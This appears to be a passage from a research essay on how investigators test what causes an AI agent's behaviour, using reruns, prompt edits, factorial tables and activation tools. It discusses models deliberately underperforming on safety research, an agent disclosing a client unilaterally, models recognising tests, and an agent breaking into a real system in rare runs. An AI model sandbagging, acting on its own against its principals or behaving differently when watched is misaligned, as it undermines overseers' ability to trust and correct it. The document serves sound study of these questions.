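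Reading one run closely wouldn't reveal this gap, which appears only in the aggregate. The model fails most items under both descriptions, so one more failure is unremarkable. Differences in task difficulty, the main problem with pooled statistics, shouldn't explain the gap because the tasks are matched. With 100 independent items under each description, chance alone would produce a gap of at least six points about one time in five, but with 1,000 items under each, it would do so less than once in ten thousand tries.

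Running an earlier model on the same items would help check the matching. If the safety versions are harder or more confusingly worded, the earlier model should probably do worse on them too.

With enough items, the comparison would be good evidence that the description affects how well the model performs, but it would not show why. The model might have ethical doubts about some of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitors. It might dislike research that could lead to closer control of AI systems. Or something in its training might have made it put less effort into anything that looks like a safety test.

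Changing the content of the safety tasks could help distinguish some of these explanations. A model with ethical doubts should do worse on a task about evading monitors but perform normally on one about making monitors more accurate. A model that objected to being controlled should do worse on both. If a model did badly on any task described with the word "safety", even one about bridge safety, the word itself would be the more likely cause. Giving the model an easy way to decline would also help. A model that was merely uneasy should often decline, while one that wanted the research to fail might prefer to accept the work and do it badly.

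### Edits that change more than intended

An edit meant to change one condition can also affect behaviour in unintended ways. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted models partway through their reasoning, added one sentence and checked which action the models now preferred. A neutral sentence that named no action still changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cases. If adding a sentence about ethics changes behaviour by ten percentage points, researchers should compare that with the effect of adding a neutral sentence, because some of the change may come from the interruption.

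Edits with a clear purpose can have side effects too. Aditya and Gerson wrote a variant of the funding case in which the government used the product to relocate people and build infrastructure. Adding a general statement that everything was lawful cut disclosure from 62% to 33%, but a statement that cited particular laws cut it only to 46%. If Kimi simply cared about legality, the better-supported statement should have had at least as large an effect. Aditya and Gerson don't know why it didn't.

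One way to check an edit is to see whether it changed the reasoning it was meant to change. When the product tracked vehicles instead of people, Kimi K2.5's justifications no longer mentioned human rights, as the researchers intended. Ethical concerns more broadly fell from 84% to 26%, so the edit removed most but not all of the ethical motive. The motive's true effect may therefore be larger than 30 points.

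The grader can also distort a comparison. Gupta and colleagues scored the same model responses using different AI judges and cut-offs, and the measured rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Using the same judge for both versions removes much of this problem but not all of it. A judge might be less likely to label an email as whistleblowing if it reveals the tracking of vehicles rather than the tracking of an ethnic minority. Some of the fall from 65% to 35% would then reflect the judge's scoring rather than a change in Kimi's behavior.

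### Causes that hide each other

Changing one condition at a time can miss a cause. Aditya and Gerson found an example after removing several reasons for Kimi K2.5 to disclose the client and then varying two more details: the country, and a passage suggesting that the company had misrepresented the client to investors.

| | Client in Myanmar | Client in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Passage on misrepresentation included | 18% | 13% |
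| Passage removed | 19% | 3% |

Compared with the top left, removing the passage alone makes no real difference to disclosure, and moving the client to Sweden alone makes only a small one. Making both changes nearly eliminates disclosure. Either reason seems to have been enough for Kimi to disclose when the other was missing. Someone who had tested each detail separately would probably have dismissed both.

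Testing every combination of details would address this problem, but the number of runs grows quickly. Six details that can each be present or absent make 64 versions, and running each version 100 times takes 6,400 runs. Investigators therefore usually have to guess which details might substitute for each other, and they can reasonably look for candidates in the chain of thought.

### Tests that the model recognises

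A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently from one that doesn't, in which case the experiment shows only how it acts in tests. In fewer than 10% of runs, Kimi K2.5 wrote that the funding email might be a simulation, and it disclosed the client about equally often whether or not it wrote this. Aditya and Gerson excluded the runs where it did from the analysis. They also distinguish a model that finds its surroundings artificial from one that has worked out what the test measures, since only the second knows which behaviour would look good.

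This is reassuring, but it covers only the suspicions that Kimi wrote down. Karvonen and colleagues say that no clean experiment exists for some causes, such as an agent's unspoken awareness that it is being tested. Making a scenario more realistic also changes its length, details and perhaps what seems to be at stake, so a change in behaviour could come from any of these.

### Incidents that nobody can rerun

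All of these methods need a way to run the agent again, which the Hugging Face investigators did not have for the main model. Rare behaviour is hard to test even with a perfect copy of the agent and its surroundings. If an agent breaks into a real system in one run out of 23,500, as in Anthropic's first search, investigators need about 235,000 runs to see ten more break-ins, and as many again for each change they want to test. They can avoid many of these runs by restarting the agent shortly before the break-in, but then they learn only about the last steps that led to it.

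Investigators usually start with a specific event. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* cites work by Schneider and Breitinger, who ask whether an AI system caused the event and, if so, what triggered it. Reruns instead show what makes such an event more or less likely. If removing a sentence from the prompt cuts a behaviour from 65% to 35% of runs, the sentence probably made the difference in some of the original runs, but nobody can be certain which ones.

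When investigators can't rerun an incident, they might look for its cause in the model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues tested this approach on cases in which they already knew the effect of an edit. An AI predictor read the transcript and estimated whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. Giving it any of three tools that analyse activations did not improve its predictions. One was the natural language autoencoder, the kind of tool that Anthropic used on Mythos 5. For edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The same kinds of tools have, though, helped to find unusual behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Most of Karvonen and colleagues' test cases were ordinary conversations with fairly small models, but nobody has shown that the tools do better on long runs by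 agents.

Investigators can also ask the model how a change would affect its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the training considerably improved their predictions. They also trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the researchers found no evidence that either had special knowledge of its own workings. An agent's account of what it would have done differently may still be right, but on this evidence it deserves no more trust than a prediction from another model trained on data about the same agent.
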